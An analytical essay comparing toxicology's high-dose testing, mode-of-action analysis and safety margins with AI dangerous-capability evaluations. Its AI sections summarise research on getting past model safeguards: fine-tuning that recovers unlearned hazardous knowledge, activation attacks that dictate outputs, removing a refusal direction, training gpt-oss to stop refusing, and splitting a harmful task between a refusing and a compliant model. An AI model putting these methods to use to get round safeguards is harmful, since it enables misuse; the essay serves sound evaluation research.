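In their 2000 paper, Ames and Gold agreed that the sample was probably biased but doubted that bias explained the high rate. Drug companies try to avoid carcinogens, yet 117 of 241 drugs with reported cancer tests were positive. Chemicals that cause mutations test positive 80% of the time, compared with 50% for other chemicals, so scientists should have concentrated on them if suspicion had been the main reason for testing. But 55% of the tested chemicals don't cause mutations. Ames and Gold added that experts disagreed widely when they tried in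 1990 to predict the results of coming two-year studies, so nobody could have been very good at picking out carcinogens in advance. That is hard to reconcile with the figures from Fung and colleagues, in which suspected carcinogens tested positive more than three times as often as other chemicals.

The count also depends on the number of animals. According to *New views on the hypothesis of respiratory cancer risk from soluble nickel*, Gaylor estimated that about 92% of chemicals would be positive at the maximum tolerated dose if each group had around 200 animals. If this is right, many of the 133 chemicals were negative only because 50 animals were too few to show a weak effect, and a positive result at that dose barely distinguishes one chemical from another.

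### Damage without tumours, and tumours without damage

If dying cells cause the tumours, tumours should appear where cells are dying. The National Research Council's 1993 review examined two analyses that had looked for this pattern in government studies of a total of 130 chemicals. Most of the carcinogens caused tumours in organs that also showed long-term damage. But many of them also damaged other organs without causing tumours there, and some caused tumours where pathologists had seen no damage.

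The antibiotic nitrofurantoin damaged the kidneys of rats and the ovaries of mice, and tumours followed in both organs. It also damaged the testes of both species, but no tumours followed there. In another experiment, researchers gave *p*-methoxyphenol to rats that had already received a carcinogen. It injured and thickened the lining of the forestomach, more so at higher doses, but did not increase the number of tumours.

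These results show that damage alone is not enough to cause cancer, but they don't refute Ames and Gold. The pathologists looked for visible injuries and did not measure cell division, which can speed up without visible change. Early damage might also heal before anyone looks for it, leaving only the tumours. The council concluded only that toxicity can lead to cancer, and reached no consensus on how generally this explains the tumours in high-dose tests.

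### What a positive result is worth

Defenders of high-dose tests, including Melnick and colleagues, also say that the tests have detected every known human carcinogen that scientists have adequately tested. But in *Cell proliferation and carcinogenesis*, the pathologist Samuel Cohen (2024) writes that many drugs that suppress the immune system are negative in the two-year rodent test, although they are well known to cause cancer in people. The disagreement may partly depend on which studies count as adequate.

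Even if rodent tests detected every human carcinogen, a positive result would not be very informative. If 5% of chemicals cause cancer in people, and rodent tests are positive for all of these and for half of the other chemicals, a negative result lowers the chance that a chemical causes human cancer from 5% to zero, but a positive result raises it only to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.475), or about 10%.

Data on drugs suggest that rodent tests often give false positives. *Moving Forward in Human Cancer Risk Assessment* (Paules, Aubrecht and colleagues, 2010) reports that about half of the drugs people take for long periods cause tumours in rodents, while studies of patients have identified only 20 as human carcinogens. Such studies can miss small increases in risk, so the true number may be higher. The paper also notes that most known human carcinogens cause tumours in rodents within 12 months, whereas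 many of the tumours in two-year studies appear only after 18 months or more. The late tumours may come from a different mechanism, though a weak carcinogen might also take longer to act.

### A split committee

The National Research Council reports that its 17-member committee could not agree on whether to recommend that laboratories keep using the maximum tolerated dose. Eleven members wanted every study to include it, along with lower doses of between a half and a tenth of it, or even less. If a chemical was negative in both sexes of two species, testing could generally stop. If it was positive, further studies should investigate how it caused the tumours and whether the same could happen in people.

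The other six wanted a panel of experts to choose the doses after shorter studies had shown how the chemical harms the animals. They thought the top dose should be the highest one likely to give results relevant to people, which might be much lower than the highest one the animals could tolerate. They argued that the purpose of the test had changed from finding out whether chemicals could cause cancer in animals at all to finding out which ones posed a substantial risk to people.

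Both groups wanted evidence about mechanism but disagreed about when to collect it. The majority preferred to run the high-dose test first and interpret it afterwards. Its members thought no proposed mechanism was yet well enough established to justify a lower top dose, and warned that lower doses would make the test less sensitive. Neither side could show how many human carcinogens a less sensitive test would miss, because the committee had not investigated this.

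The majority's order suits AI evaluation better, because a tampering test takes few resources to run and doesn't rule out gentler tests later. But it works only if someone follows up. If a laboratory publishes the result of the harsh test and never investigates the mechanism, the problem the minority raised remains unsolved.

### How a mode-of-action analysis works

Cohen points out that anyone who applies an animal result to people assumes both that what happens in the animal also happens in people and that what happens at the test dose also happens at the doses people receive. A mode-of-action analysis checks both assumptions for one chemical at a time.

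Assessors first propose a chain of events leading from the chemical to the tumour. They then look for evidence that each event happens at the doses that cause tumours, that it happens before the tumours appear, and that preventing it prevents them. If the evidence supports this chain in animals, they ask whether it could occur in people. If it could not, they disregard the tumours when judging the risk to people. If it could, but only above a certain dose, they can set a limit below that dose. If they don't know, they normally assume that the animal result applies to people.

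In the 1970s, scientists found that rats, mainly males, developed bladder tumours when fed very large amounts of the sweetener saccharin. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban in 1977, but Congress required a warning label instead. In the studies the National Research Council describes, saccharin made up 5% of the rats' diet. It killed cells in the bladder lining, and the growth of replacement cells raised a standard measure of cell division twofold to tenfold.

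The cause appeared to be tiny crystals that formed in the rats' urine at high doses and injured the bladder. In 1993, researchers thought the crystals were silicate, but later work identified them as mostly calcium phosphate. Without crystals there was no injury, which implied a threshold dose. Cohen notes that large doses of other sodium salts, including forms of vitamin C and baking soda, also cause bladder tumours in rats, so saccharin itself was probably not the cause. Human urine has a different composition and doesn't form these crystals in the same way. The US National Toxicology Program removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000, and Congress dropped the warning label the same year.

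**d-Limonene**, which gives orange peel its smell, caused kidney tumours in male rats, but not in female rats or in mice of either sex. The livers of adult male rats make large amounts of a protein called α2u-globulin, which passes into the kidneys, where cells normally break it down. A substance the body makes from d-limonene binds to the protein and slows its breakdown. The protein builds up and kills kidney cells, others divide to replace them, and some of the new cells become cancerous.

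The best test of this chain used a strain of rat whose males don't make α2u-globulin. d-Limonene did not harm their kidneys in the same way or promote kidney tumours. People don't make the protein either, and regulators generally disregard rat kidney tumours when the evidence shows they arise in this way. Critics have objected that scientists had attributed the rat tumours from petrol and the solvent trichloroethylene to the same protein, yet studies of people link both to kidney cancer. Defenders reply that such an association can't establish the mechanism, and a chemical can cause kidney cancer in more than one way.

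Formaldehyde irritates human noses as well as rat noses, so the argument here is about dose. Monticello, Swenberg and colleagues (1996) had rats breathe it for up to two years. The last column shows what a straight line from the highest concentration to zero would predict.

| Formaldehyde in air (parts per million) | Rats with nasal cancer | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0% | 2% |
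| 2 | 0% | 6% |
| 6 | 1% | 19% |
| 10 | 22% | 31% |
| 15 | 47% | 47% |

The straight line greatly overstates the risk at 6 parts per million. Cell division in the nose rose steeply over much the same range of doses as the tumours, as Ames and Gold would expect. In 1990 they cited formaldehyde as an example of a chemical that damages DNA yet has a sharply curved dose response. But finding no tumours in about 90 rats at 2 parts per million can't rule out a true rate of 3%, let alone one in a million. Formaldehyde can damage DNA without killing cells, so a small risk might remain at doses too low to speed up cell division.

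In 2024, based on cancers among exposed workers, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that inhaled formaldehyde causes cancer in people and kept its assumption that the risk is proportional to dose at low doses. In December 2025, it proposed assuming a threshold instead, arguing that a level low enough to prevent irritation would also prevent cancer. Opponents point out that some studies also link formaldehyde to leukaemia, which irritation of the nose would not explain.

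### When a plausible mechanism is wrong

Assessors can dismiss a real hazard because they find a proposed mechanism persuasive. In 2000, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) lowered its cancer classification of the plastics chemical DEHP, although DEHP caused liver tumours in rats and mice. Its panel accepted that the tumours arose when DEHP increased the number of peroxisomes, small structures inside liver cells, and that this didn't happen in people or other primates.

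DEHP was thought to cause liver tumours by switching on a receptor called PPARα. But in 2007, another group gave DEHP to mice without a working receptor, and the mice still developed liver tumours. Melnick and colleagues took this as a warning against relying on mechanisms that nobody has properly tested. IARC later restored DEHP to its list of possible human carcinogens. Cohen still considers liver tumours in animals from chemicals that activate this receptor irrelevant to people.

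The strongest evidence in all these cases came from removing a supposed cause and seeing whether the harm disappeared. The harm disappeared in rats without the kidney protein but persisted in mice without the receptor. Observing that damage and tumours occur together could not have settled either case. Bhattacharya and colleagues complain that most research on mechanisms has gone into deciding whether the dose-response curve is a straight line or has a threshold, or into showing that particular rodent tumours aren't relevant to people. They would rather scientists used knowledge of the mechanism to predict the whole curve.

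### Releasing knowledge and teaching it

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on dangerous questions by releasing knowledge the model already has or by teaching it something new from the tester's training data. The two look identical in the final score, but someone might get the same knowledge out of the original model with a prompt only in the first case.

Evaluators can tell the two apart by varying what they train on and for how long.

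| Fine-tuning | If the knowledge was hidden | If it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| One update on harmless text | The score may jump | Little or no change |
| Longer training on unrelated text | The score may recover | Little or no change |
| Long training on hazardous text | A quick rise towards the original score | A slower rise that depends on what the text contains |

By this test, the large gains that Che and colleagues obtained from a single update on harmless biology came mostly from releasing knowledge the model already had. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that even fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the subject recovered most of the hazardous knowledge from a model treated with RMU, one of the methods that Che and colleagues also tested. By contrast, training on Wikipedia text recovered nothing in the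 models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on filtered data, as one would expect if those models had never learned the hazardous knowledge.

Results from long training on hazardous text are the hardest to interpret, because the training can both restore suppressed knowledge and teach new knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to separate the two effects. They chose facts that can't be worked out from one another, made a model unlearn all of them, then fine-tuned it on some and tested it on the rest. The model recovered 88% of its pre-unlearning accuracy. Nearly all the supposedly deleted knowledge was still in the weights, since the fine-tuning could not have taught the model the facts in the test.

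A second model can serve as a control, as the rats without the kidney protein did. Suppose fine-tuning on a set of biology papers raises an unlearned model's score by 35 points, and raises the score of a similar model that was never trained on the subject by 5 points. Then about 5 of the 35 points probably come from teaching the model new material, and the other 30 from releasing knowledge it already had. This estimate assumes that both models learn equally fast, which may not be true. A model that already knows part of a subject can learn the rest more easily.

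For all of these tests, a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. If a short run of fine-tuning recovers nothing, the knowledge may be absent, or the safeguard may have made the fine-tuning itself fail, as it apparently did in the TAR model that Qi and colleagues attacked.

### Answers that the attacker supplies

Activation attacks raise a more extreme version of the problem, because the attacker can insert the answer directly. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) changed the activations at a few positions in the text and made models produce exact sequences he had chosen in advance, in some cases up to 1,000 tokens long. The number of tokens he could control grew in proportion to the number of positions he changed.

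Fort measured the attacker's control in bits and found that fixing one bit of the output took roughly 16 to 25 bits of control over the activations, across models that varied about a hundredfold in size. A vector of 2,560 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, contains 40,960 bits. At 20 bits of control per bit of output, changing the vector could fix about 2,048 bits. Specifying a token from a list of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the attacker could dictate about 131 tokens, or most of a paragraph.

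This attack can make a model output a dangerous paragraph even if the model contains no other information about the subject. The attacker must already have the paragraph to find the change that produces it. The output is therefore not evidence of what the model can do, just as a tumour injected into a rat is not evidence that the rat's diet causes cancer.

Che and colleagues require one change to work for every question, which makes dictation much harder but may not rule it out. The answers to 1,000 four-choice questions amount to only 2,000 bits. If Fort's exchange rate also held across many questions at once, which is far from certain, one vector of 2,560 numbers would be just large enough to hold the whole answer key. A tester can remove this doubt by developing the attack on one set of questions and scoring it on another, because an answer key for the first set is useless for the second.

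Later work shows a milder form of the problem. In the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, activation attacks probably only made the models better at guessing on multiple-choice tests. Asking for written answers to new questions would therefore expose both attacks that supply the model with answers and attacks that only improve its test-taking.

### Different routes past a refusal

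When the safeguard is refusal rather than unlearning, tampering and prompting may or may not defeat it in the same way. Even two kinds of fine-tuning may defeat it differently. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) divides refusal into three stages: the model recognizes that a request is harmful, begins its answer in a refusing tone, and completes the refusal. The paper compares fine-tuning on openly harmful examples with fine-tuning on harmless examples that give the model a new, always obedient identity.

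To find where each attack did its damage, the researchers copied activations between the original and attacked models and trained simple classifiers to detect whether a model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Both attacks disrupted the last two stages, to different degrees and in different ways. Only the openly harmful examples substantially disrupted the recognition of harm. A defence that protects recognition might therefore stop one attack but not the other, even though both produce similar-looking answers.

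There is also good evidence that tampering and prompting overlap. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models and found in each a single direction in the activations that largely controlled whether the model refused. Removing it made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They also found that a prompt attack, which appends an optimized string of tokens to a request, suppressed the same direction. This is close to what a shared mechanism requires, but they examined the prompt attack in only one small model.

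Other results suggest that more than one direction is involved. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction for the model's internal representation of how harmful a request is and another for whether the model refuses. Some prompt attacks weakened the refusal signal but left the representation of harm intact, and fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests left that representation largely unchanged. Leong and colleagues found a different result for openly harmful examples, perhaps because the two teams used different models and ways of measuring recognition of harm.

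On this evidence, some tampering attacks and some prompts share a mechanism, but an evaluator can't assume that any particular pair does. The evaluator could test a pair by restoring the part of the model that tampering disabled and checking whether the prompt attack then fails too, much as toxicologists use mode-of-action analysis. If restoring the refusal direction blocks both attacks, they probably rely on the same weakness. If it blocks only the tampering attack, whether one attack succeeds is poor evidence of whether the other will.

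### High ceilings and false reassurance

When tampering succeeds by a route that prompts can't take, it tends to overestimate what prompts can achieve. Suppose prompts could raise a model's score to 0.35 at most, while fine-tuning teaches it enough to score 0.70. The higher score is still a valid upper bound for prompts, just as the tumour rate in male rats given d-limonene is almost certainly higher than the rate in people who eat oranges. But a developer who relied on that bound would restrict a model that might be safe to offer through prompts alone.

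Such a ceiling can still be useful if it is low. The National Research Council suggested using an untested chemical's maximum tolerated dose to estimate an upper bound on its cancer potency, without knowing whether or how the chemical causes cancer. If that bound implied only a small risk to people, the chemical could be given low priority for testing. Similarly, if a tester teaches a model everything in a large set of hazardous papers and the model still can't help a novice, it matters little how much of its score came from the teaching, provided the tester has also looked for prompts that work by other routes.

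A difference in mechanism is more dangerous when tampering fails. Suppose a safeguard works only by making gradients explode during fine-tuning, as TAR apparently did. A tester fine-tunes the model, records a score of 0.28 and calls it resistant. But a user's prompt involves no training, so the safeguard does nothing to stop it, and the prompt might score 0.50. Toxicologists could make the same mistake with the immune-suppressing drugs that Cohen describes. These drugs cause cancer in people partly by letting dormant viruses become active, so a rat that doesn't carry those viruses may stay healthy at any dose it can tolerate.

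## From an upper bound on a model to a judgement about misuse

A sound upper bound on the harmful help that prompting can elicit from a model isn't yet an upper bound on harm in the world, because harm also depends on the rest of the system and on the purposes and skills of the people using it. Similarly, a toxicologist who knows what a chemical does to rats can't judge its risk to people without knowing how much of it they swallow.

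The system may give users less than the model could, because the provider can filter requests and answers. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested an OpenAI model with and without its trained refusals for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The version without refusals set a record on a task that involved evading the checks DNA suppliers run on orders, though its method would be inconvenient in practice. The version planned for release refused the task. After release, the system refused 66% of high-risk prompts in a different test, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. Filters don't offer this protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone who runs the model can switch the filters off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

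The system may also help users more than the upper bound indicates if it has search tools or other models that the tester left out.

Harm also depends on who the users are and what they could do anyway. For one kind of attack,

extra successes = people who try × (chance with the model − chance without it).

If 1,000 novices try, and the model raises each one's chance of success from zero to 0.1%, it causes one extra success on average. If ten experts try, and the model raises each one's chance from 20% to 25%, it causes an average of half an extra success. The model's score on a test of dangerous biology is the same in both cases.

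Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 suggests the benefit varies a lot between users. Experts used the model to develop attack scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it about as useful as a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The model also made mistakes, and people who knew how to challenge it were more likely to catch them. In a separate exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease, seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But every team had the model, so nobody measured what they could have done without it.

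### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the study. Attackers can tamper with open weights too, so the results don't have to be extrapolated to attacks that use only prompts.

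The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss further but could not build an equally good model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they mainly used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for giving the desired answers. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

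They then trained gpt-oss on biology while it searched the web. The training material included public and internal question sets, and laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors that o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted. The table compares the trained model with o3, which was available only through OpenAI's services, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

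| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |

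The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused every question. After the training, it beat the experts' score of about 20%, but it remained worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

Training on cybersecurity achieved much less. The researchers gave the model a command line, a browser and 264 hacking puzzles to practise on. Its score on a separate set of professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance, and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps, every model scored zero unless it got hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. Browsing rarely helped, because the model didn't try it in 74%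 of attempts and made progress with it in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

Wallace and colleagues also tried other ways of raising the cybersecurity score, and none added more than four points. But they estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional set if it had 367 tries at each puzzle. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses might be able to try that many times, but doing so against a live system would probably attract attention.

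They acknowledge they may have missed the worst case. Their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple, and they didn't restore the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI was also testing a model it wanted to release. Still, this search was far more demanding than the 50 updates in the comparison by Che and colleagues.

### Which way the comparisons err

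Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to biological risk but would not substantially advance what models could do. This conclusion depends on how they measured the alternatives.

OpenAI's researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same training, and they say they therefore underestimated those models' worst-case capabilities. This error is cautious because it overstates what gpt-oss adds. Suppose a rival scores 0.50 as released but would score 0.58 after similar training, and the trained gpt-oss scores 0.60. The measured difference would be 0.10, when the true figure is 0.02.

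But small additions can accumulate. If ten successive releases each add 0.02, the best open model has improved by 0.20, although no single release looked important. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also considering the absolute risk.

The comparison with o3 can also be wrong in the other direction. For biology, the researchers used a helpful-only o3 as an "upper-bound proxy" for what attackers could get from o3 by evading its refusals or splitting a harmful task into innocent parts. For cybersecurity, they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High capability level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If OpenAI was right about o3, and the trained gpt-oss is generally weaker than the helpful-only o3, then the trained gpt-oss is probably below that level too.

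The same comparison is much weaker evidence that gpt-oss adds little to what people can already get. Suppose the helpful-only o3 scores 0.65 and the trained gpt-oss scores 0.60, but o3's refusals and filters hold real users to 0.40. Releasing gpt-oss then gives them an extra 0.20, even though it scores below the helpful-only o3. To show that a release adds little, an evaluator needs a *lower* bound on what people can already get.

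### Splitting a task between models

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) studied the second of the two routes that the helpful-only o3 was supposed to cover. Their attacker has several models, chooses which one to prompt at each step, and can use all the earlier answers. Many harmful tasks consist of a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. The attacker can give the first part to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and the second to a weaker model that doesn't.

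The test used 100 programming problems, each with three possible security flaws. The goal was to produce working code containing the chosen flaw. A strong model wrote secure code, and a weak one then edited it. The table gives the success rates for one strong model (Claude 3 Opus) and four weak ones.

| Weak model | Weak model alone (better of two methods) | Claude 3 Opus alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
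| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 0% | 31.3% |

An evaluator who tested Claude 3 Opus alone would have reported a rate of zero. Together with Llama 2 70B, it produced flawed code 42.7% of the time. Claude's own part of the work was harmless, so a filter on its answers would have had nothing to block. The exact rates are uncertain, since one language model wrote the problems and another, GPT-4, judged the answers, but a jump from 3% to 43% is unlikely to be an artefact of the grading.

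A helpful-only Claude 3 Opus would probably have given a valid upper bound in this case, though Jones and colleagues didn't test one. The strong models failed because they refused, and the weak ones mostly because they couldn't write the code. A strong model that never refused could probably have done both parts itself.

The proxy is less reliable when the second model can do something that the first can't. Let F be the released model, F\* its helpful-only version and W another model. If F\* can do everything F can, then

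M(F with W) ≤ M(F\* with W).

But the tester usually measures F\* alone. Suppose a task has two independent parts, and F\* succeeds at the first 90% of the time and at the second 30% of the time. It then completes the whole task 27% of the time. Using a specialized model that succeeds at the second part 80% of the time raises this to 72%. The helpful-only score of 27% is then far too low as an upper bound on misuse, even if F\* never refuses.

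Testers can fix this by giving the helpful-only model access to the other models an attacker could use. Even then, the bound can become outdated without any change to the tested model, because someone may release a better model to combine with it. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use.

### Helpful-only models in 2026

Developers still relied on helpful-only versions in 2026, but these didn't always behave like upper bounds. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for its expert exercises and some of its automated tests, because refusals could have lowered the final model's scores. The snapshot still occasionally refused or underperformed on dual-use or harmful tasks, though Anthropic thought this made no significant difference to its conclusions.

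OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the released model with a helpful-only version on several tests of biological design.

| Test | Released model | Helpful-only version | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

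On the first test the helpful-only version did worse, so its score alone would have been too low. OpenAI rightly reported the better of the two results. The differences on the second and third tests are small, as expected if the released model wasn't refusing much. For the third test, OpenAI also gave the models specialized biological AI tools, so the test covered at least some combinations of models and tools.

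For four other biology tests, OpenAI used the released model and counted each refusal as a correct answer. It calls the result a "conservative upper bound on performance". Counting refusals this way raised the score on a 60-question test of hands-on knowledge from 63% to 90%, above the experts' 80%. The figures imply 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. If the model had answered the refused questions as accurately as the others, it would have scored 38/44, or 86%.

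The same card also describes OpenAI's evaluations as a lower bound on what the model could do. The two descriptions are compatible because they concern different sources of error. Counting refusals as successes limits how much capability the refusals could have hidden, but it doesn't account for the 6 wrong answers, some of which the model might have got right with a better prompt, more time or further training.

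In an update to its GPT-5.6 documentation, OpenAI also wrote that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. Maximum effort, like the strongest setting of any attack, gives an upper bound only if performance never falls as effort rises, and the bound applies only to the prompts and tools tested.

### What the EU code requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, addresses several of these gaps. Companies that sign it agree to test their most advanced models at least as skilfully as the attackers they are worried about, using methods such as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. The tests must also match the tools and software people will use with the model. Where appropriate, testers should get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. The code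 suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

Companies must also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the test, tests that failed to draw out its full abilities, and attackers who get around the safeguards. The code lists the past accuracy of similar assessments as a factor to consider. It also treats the number and ability of potential attackers, and interactions with other AI models, as possible sources of risk.

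But the code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and that companies explain it. It doesn't specify a size or units. Each company also defines its own risk levels. Two companies could therefore get the same test result, choose different margins and reach opposite decisions, and both comply. A fixed number would be easier to enforce, but nobody has the data to choose a good one.

### How toxicologists choose a margin

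Toxicologists do use fixed safety factors, and the best known is 100. In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposed limiting people's intake of a food additive to a hundredth of the highest dose that did not harm animals. They chose the figure largely by judgement. Toxicologists later interpreted it as the product of the two usual factors of ten, and in the 1990s they split each of those into smaller factors.

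| Source of difference | Amount of the chemical that reaches the tissues | Sensitivity of the tissues | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between animals and people | 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Among people | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |

The factor of 4 is close to the difference between rats and people under the EPA's body-weight rule. Dividing the total factor this way lets assessors replace a default with data. If measurements show that the same dose per kilogram produces the same concentration in human and rat tissue, the 4 becomes 1 and the total falls from 100 to 25. Poor data can raise the total, because assessors may add a factor for a study that was too short or in which every dose tested caused harm.

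Regulators can also work in the other direction and ask how far people's actual intake is below a dose that harmed animals. The margin of exposure is

dose from the animal study ÷ human intake.

A margin of exposure measures the distance between two doses. One is usually the lower confidence limit on the benchmark dose, the dose that causes a chosen increase in harm. Unlike the old linearized multistage limit, the margin doesn't give a probability of cancer, and the assessor has to judge whether it is large enough.

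Acrylamide, which forms when people fry or bake starchy food, shows why the answer depends on the type of harm. In 2015 the European Food Safety Authority used a benchmark dose limit of 430 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day for nerve damage in rats, and 170 for tumours in mice. Both correspond to a 10% increase. The toddlers with the highest exposure took in about 3.4 micrograms per kilogram per day, so their margins were

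430 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 126 for nerve damage, and 170 ÷ 3.4 = 50 for cancer.

The authority was not concerned about nerve damage, for which a margin of about 100 is usually enough. For chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, it looks for a margin of at least 10,000. That is the usual 100 multiplied by another 100, because the starting dose does cause tumours and nobody knows the shape of the curve below it. Even at the lowest average intake for adults, about 0.4 micrograms, the margin was only 425, so the authority concluded that acrylamide in food was a concern. It also said that studies of people had not shown that acrylamide in the diet causes cancer. The mouse tumours grew in a gland near the eye that people don't have, so the calculation also relied on an assumption about mechanism.

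### What would count as a dose for a model?

A margin of exposure is a meaningful ratio because both doses are in the same unit. Fine-tuning is measured in updates, steering in coefficients, and prompting in attempts or tokens. Nobody can say how many prompts equal 50 updates, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless.

Cost is the most promising common unit, at least for open-weight models. Suppose testers spend $1 million on fine-tuning a model without making it dangerous, and the likely attackers can spend $10,000. The margin is a factor of 100. But if the price of a given amount of training halves every year, an attacker with $10,000 can afford the million-dollar attack in less than seven years.

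Attackers can also share their results. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Once someone publishes an altered model, anyone can download it without repeating that person's spending. The relevant budget is therefore that of the richest attacker willing to share, not that of the typical one. Chemicals are different, because one person's large dose doesn't increase anyone else's exposure.

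Cost isn't much help for a hosted model either. Users who can't reach the weights can't alter them, however much they spend, and knowing how much fine-tuning a budget buys tells an evaluator little about what the same money could achieve through prompts. The evaluator can instead compare results on a scale of harm, as Che and colleagues did when they used the same multiple-choice test to measure the effects of tampering and prompting. The margin is then the difference between the measured upper bound and the score at which the model would be too dangerous to release.

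Such a margin has to cover several kinds of error. Suppose the limit is 0.60 and the best tampering score is 0.48, which leaves a margin of 0.12. If past experience suggests that prompts can beat the best tampering score by 0.04, and that search tools and other models can add another 0.10, then the margin is too small because the total could reach 0.62.

Random error can be large compared with the margin between a score and a threshold. On a test of errors in laboratory protocols, GPT-6 Astra scored 45.4% with refusals counted as correct, 8.6 points below OpenAI's threshold of 54%. The test has 108 questions, so the standard error is about 4.8 points. Another set of equally difficult questions could easily have given a score several points closer to the threshold.

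To justify a margin, evaluators would need a record of how wrong earlier ceilings were. For each model, they would publish the ceiling before release, then keep searching for better prompts and record the highest score anyone obtained through the deployed system. If a margin held for all of 59 independent releases, they could say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about 5% of the time. The 65 models that Che and colleagues compared are too closely related to count as independent releases.

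The record might also become outdated. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models lose less of their ability under prompt attacks, so a margin that was wide enough for older models might be too narrow for newer ones.

Even a well-supported margin on a test wouldn't show how much harm a given score represents. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't, on safe tasks that need the same skills. A rise in score from 0.50 to 0.60 might make no difference to a novice who can't do the laboratory work, but it might matter to someone who can.

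### A law without a margin: Red No. 3

In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets, cakes and some medicines. Manufacturers had until January 2027 to remove it from food, and a year longer for medicines that people swallow. The FDA acted because the dye had caused thyroid tumours in male rats, not because it thought people were at risk.

In the main study, the dye made up 4% of the rats' diet, which gave the males roughly 2,500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. That is about 25,000 times the daily intake of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram that an international expert committee considers acceptable for people. At high doses, the dye interferes with thyroid hormones, and the rat's body responds by stimulating the thyroid to grow. The FDA said that the dye does not cause cancer in people this way, that people usually consume far less of it, and that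 studies in other animals and in people had not found the same effect.

None of this mattered under the Delaney clause, which Congress applied to food additives in 1958 and to colourings in 1960. The clause forbids the FDA to approve an additive that causes cancer in people or animals, with no exception for low doses. In 1987 a federal appeals court confirmed that there was no exception for trivial risks either, in a case about two dyes for which the FDA had estimated lifetime cancer risks of one in 9 million and one in 19 billion. The FDA banned Red No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 but left it in food for another 35 years, until advocacy groups petitioned for its removal.

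The clause has some advantages. It is simple, and it prevents companies from delaying a decision with years of argument about mechanisms or low-dose risk. Such arguments have sometimes misled assessors, as they did with the plastics chemical DEHP. A food dye also has no nutritional value, so consumers lose little from a ban if manufacturers can replace the dye.

But a rule based on hazard alone treats a risk of one in 19 billion the same as a risk of one in 100. It ignores benefits and whether the substitute is more dangerous. It also becomes stricter as tests improve, even if the food stays the same. Congress accepted some of these objections in 1996, when it exempted pesticide residues from the clause and told regulators to look for a "reasonable certainty of no harm" instead.

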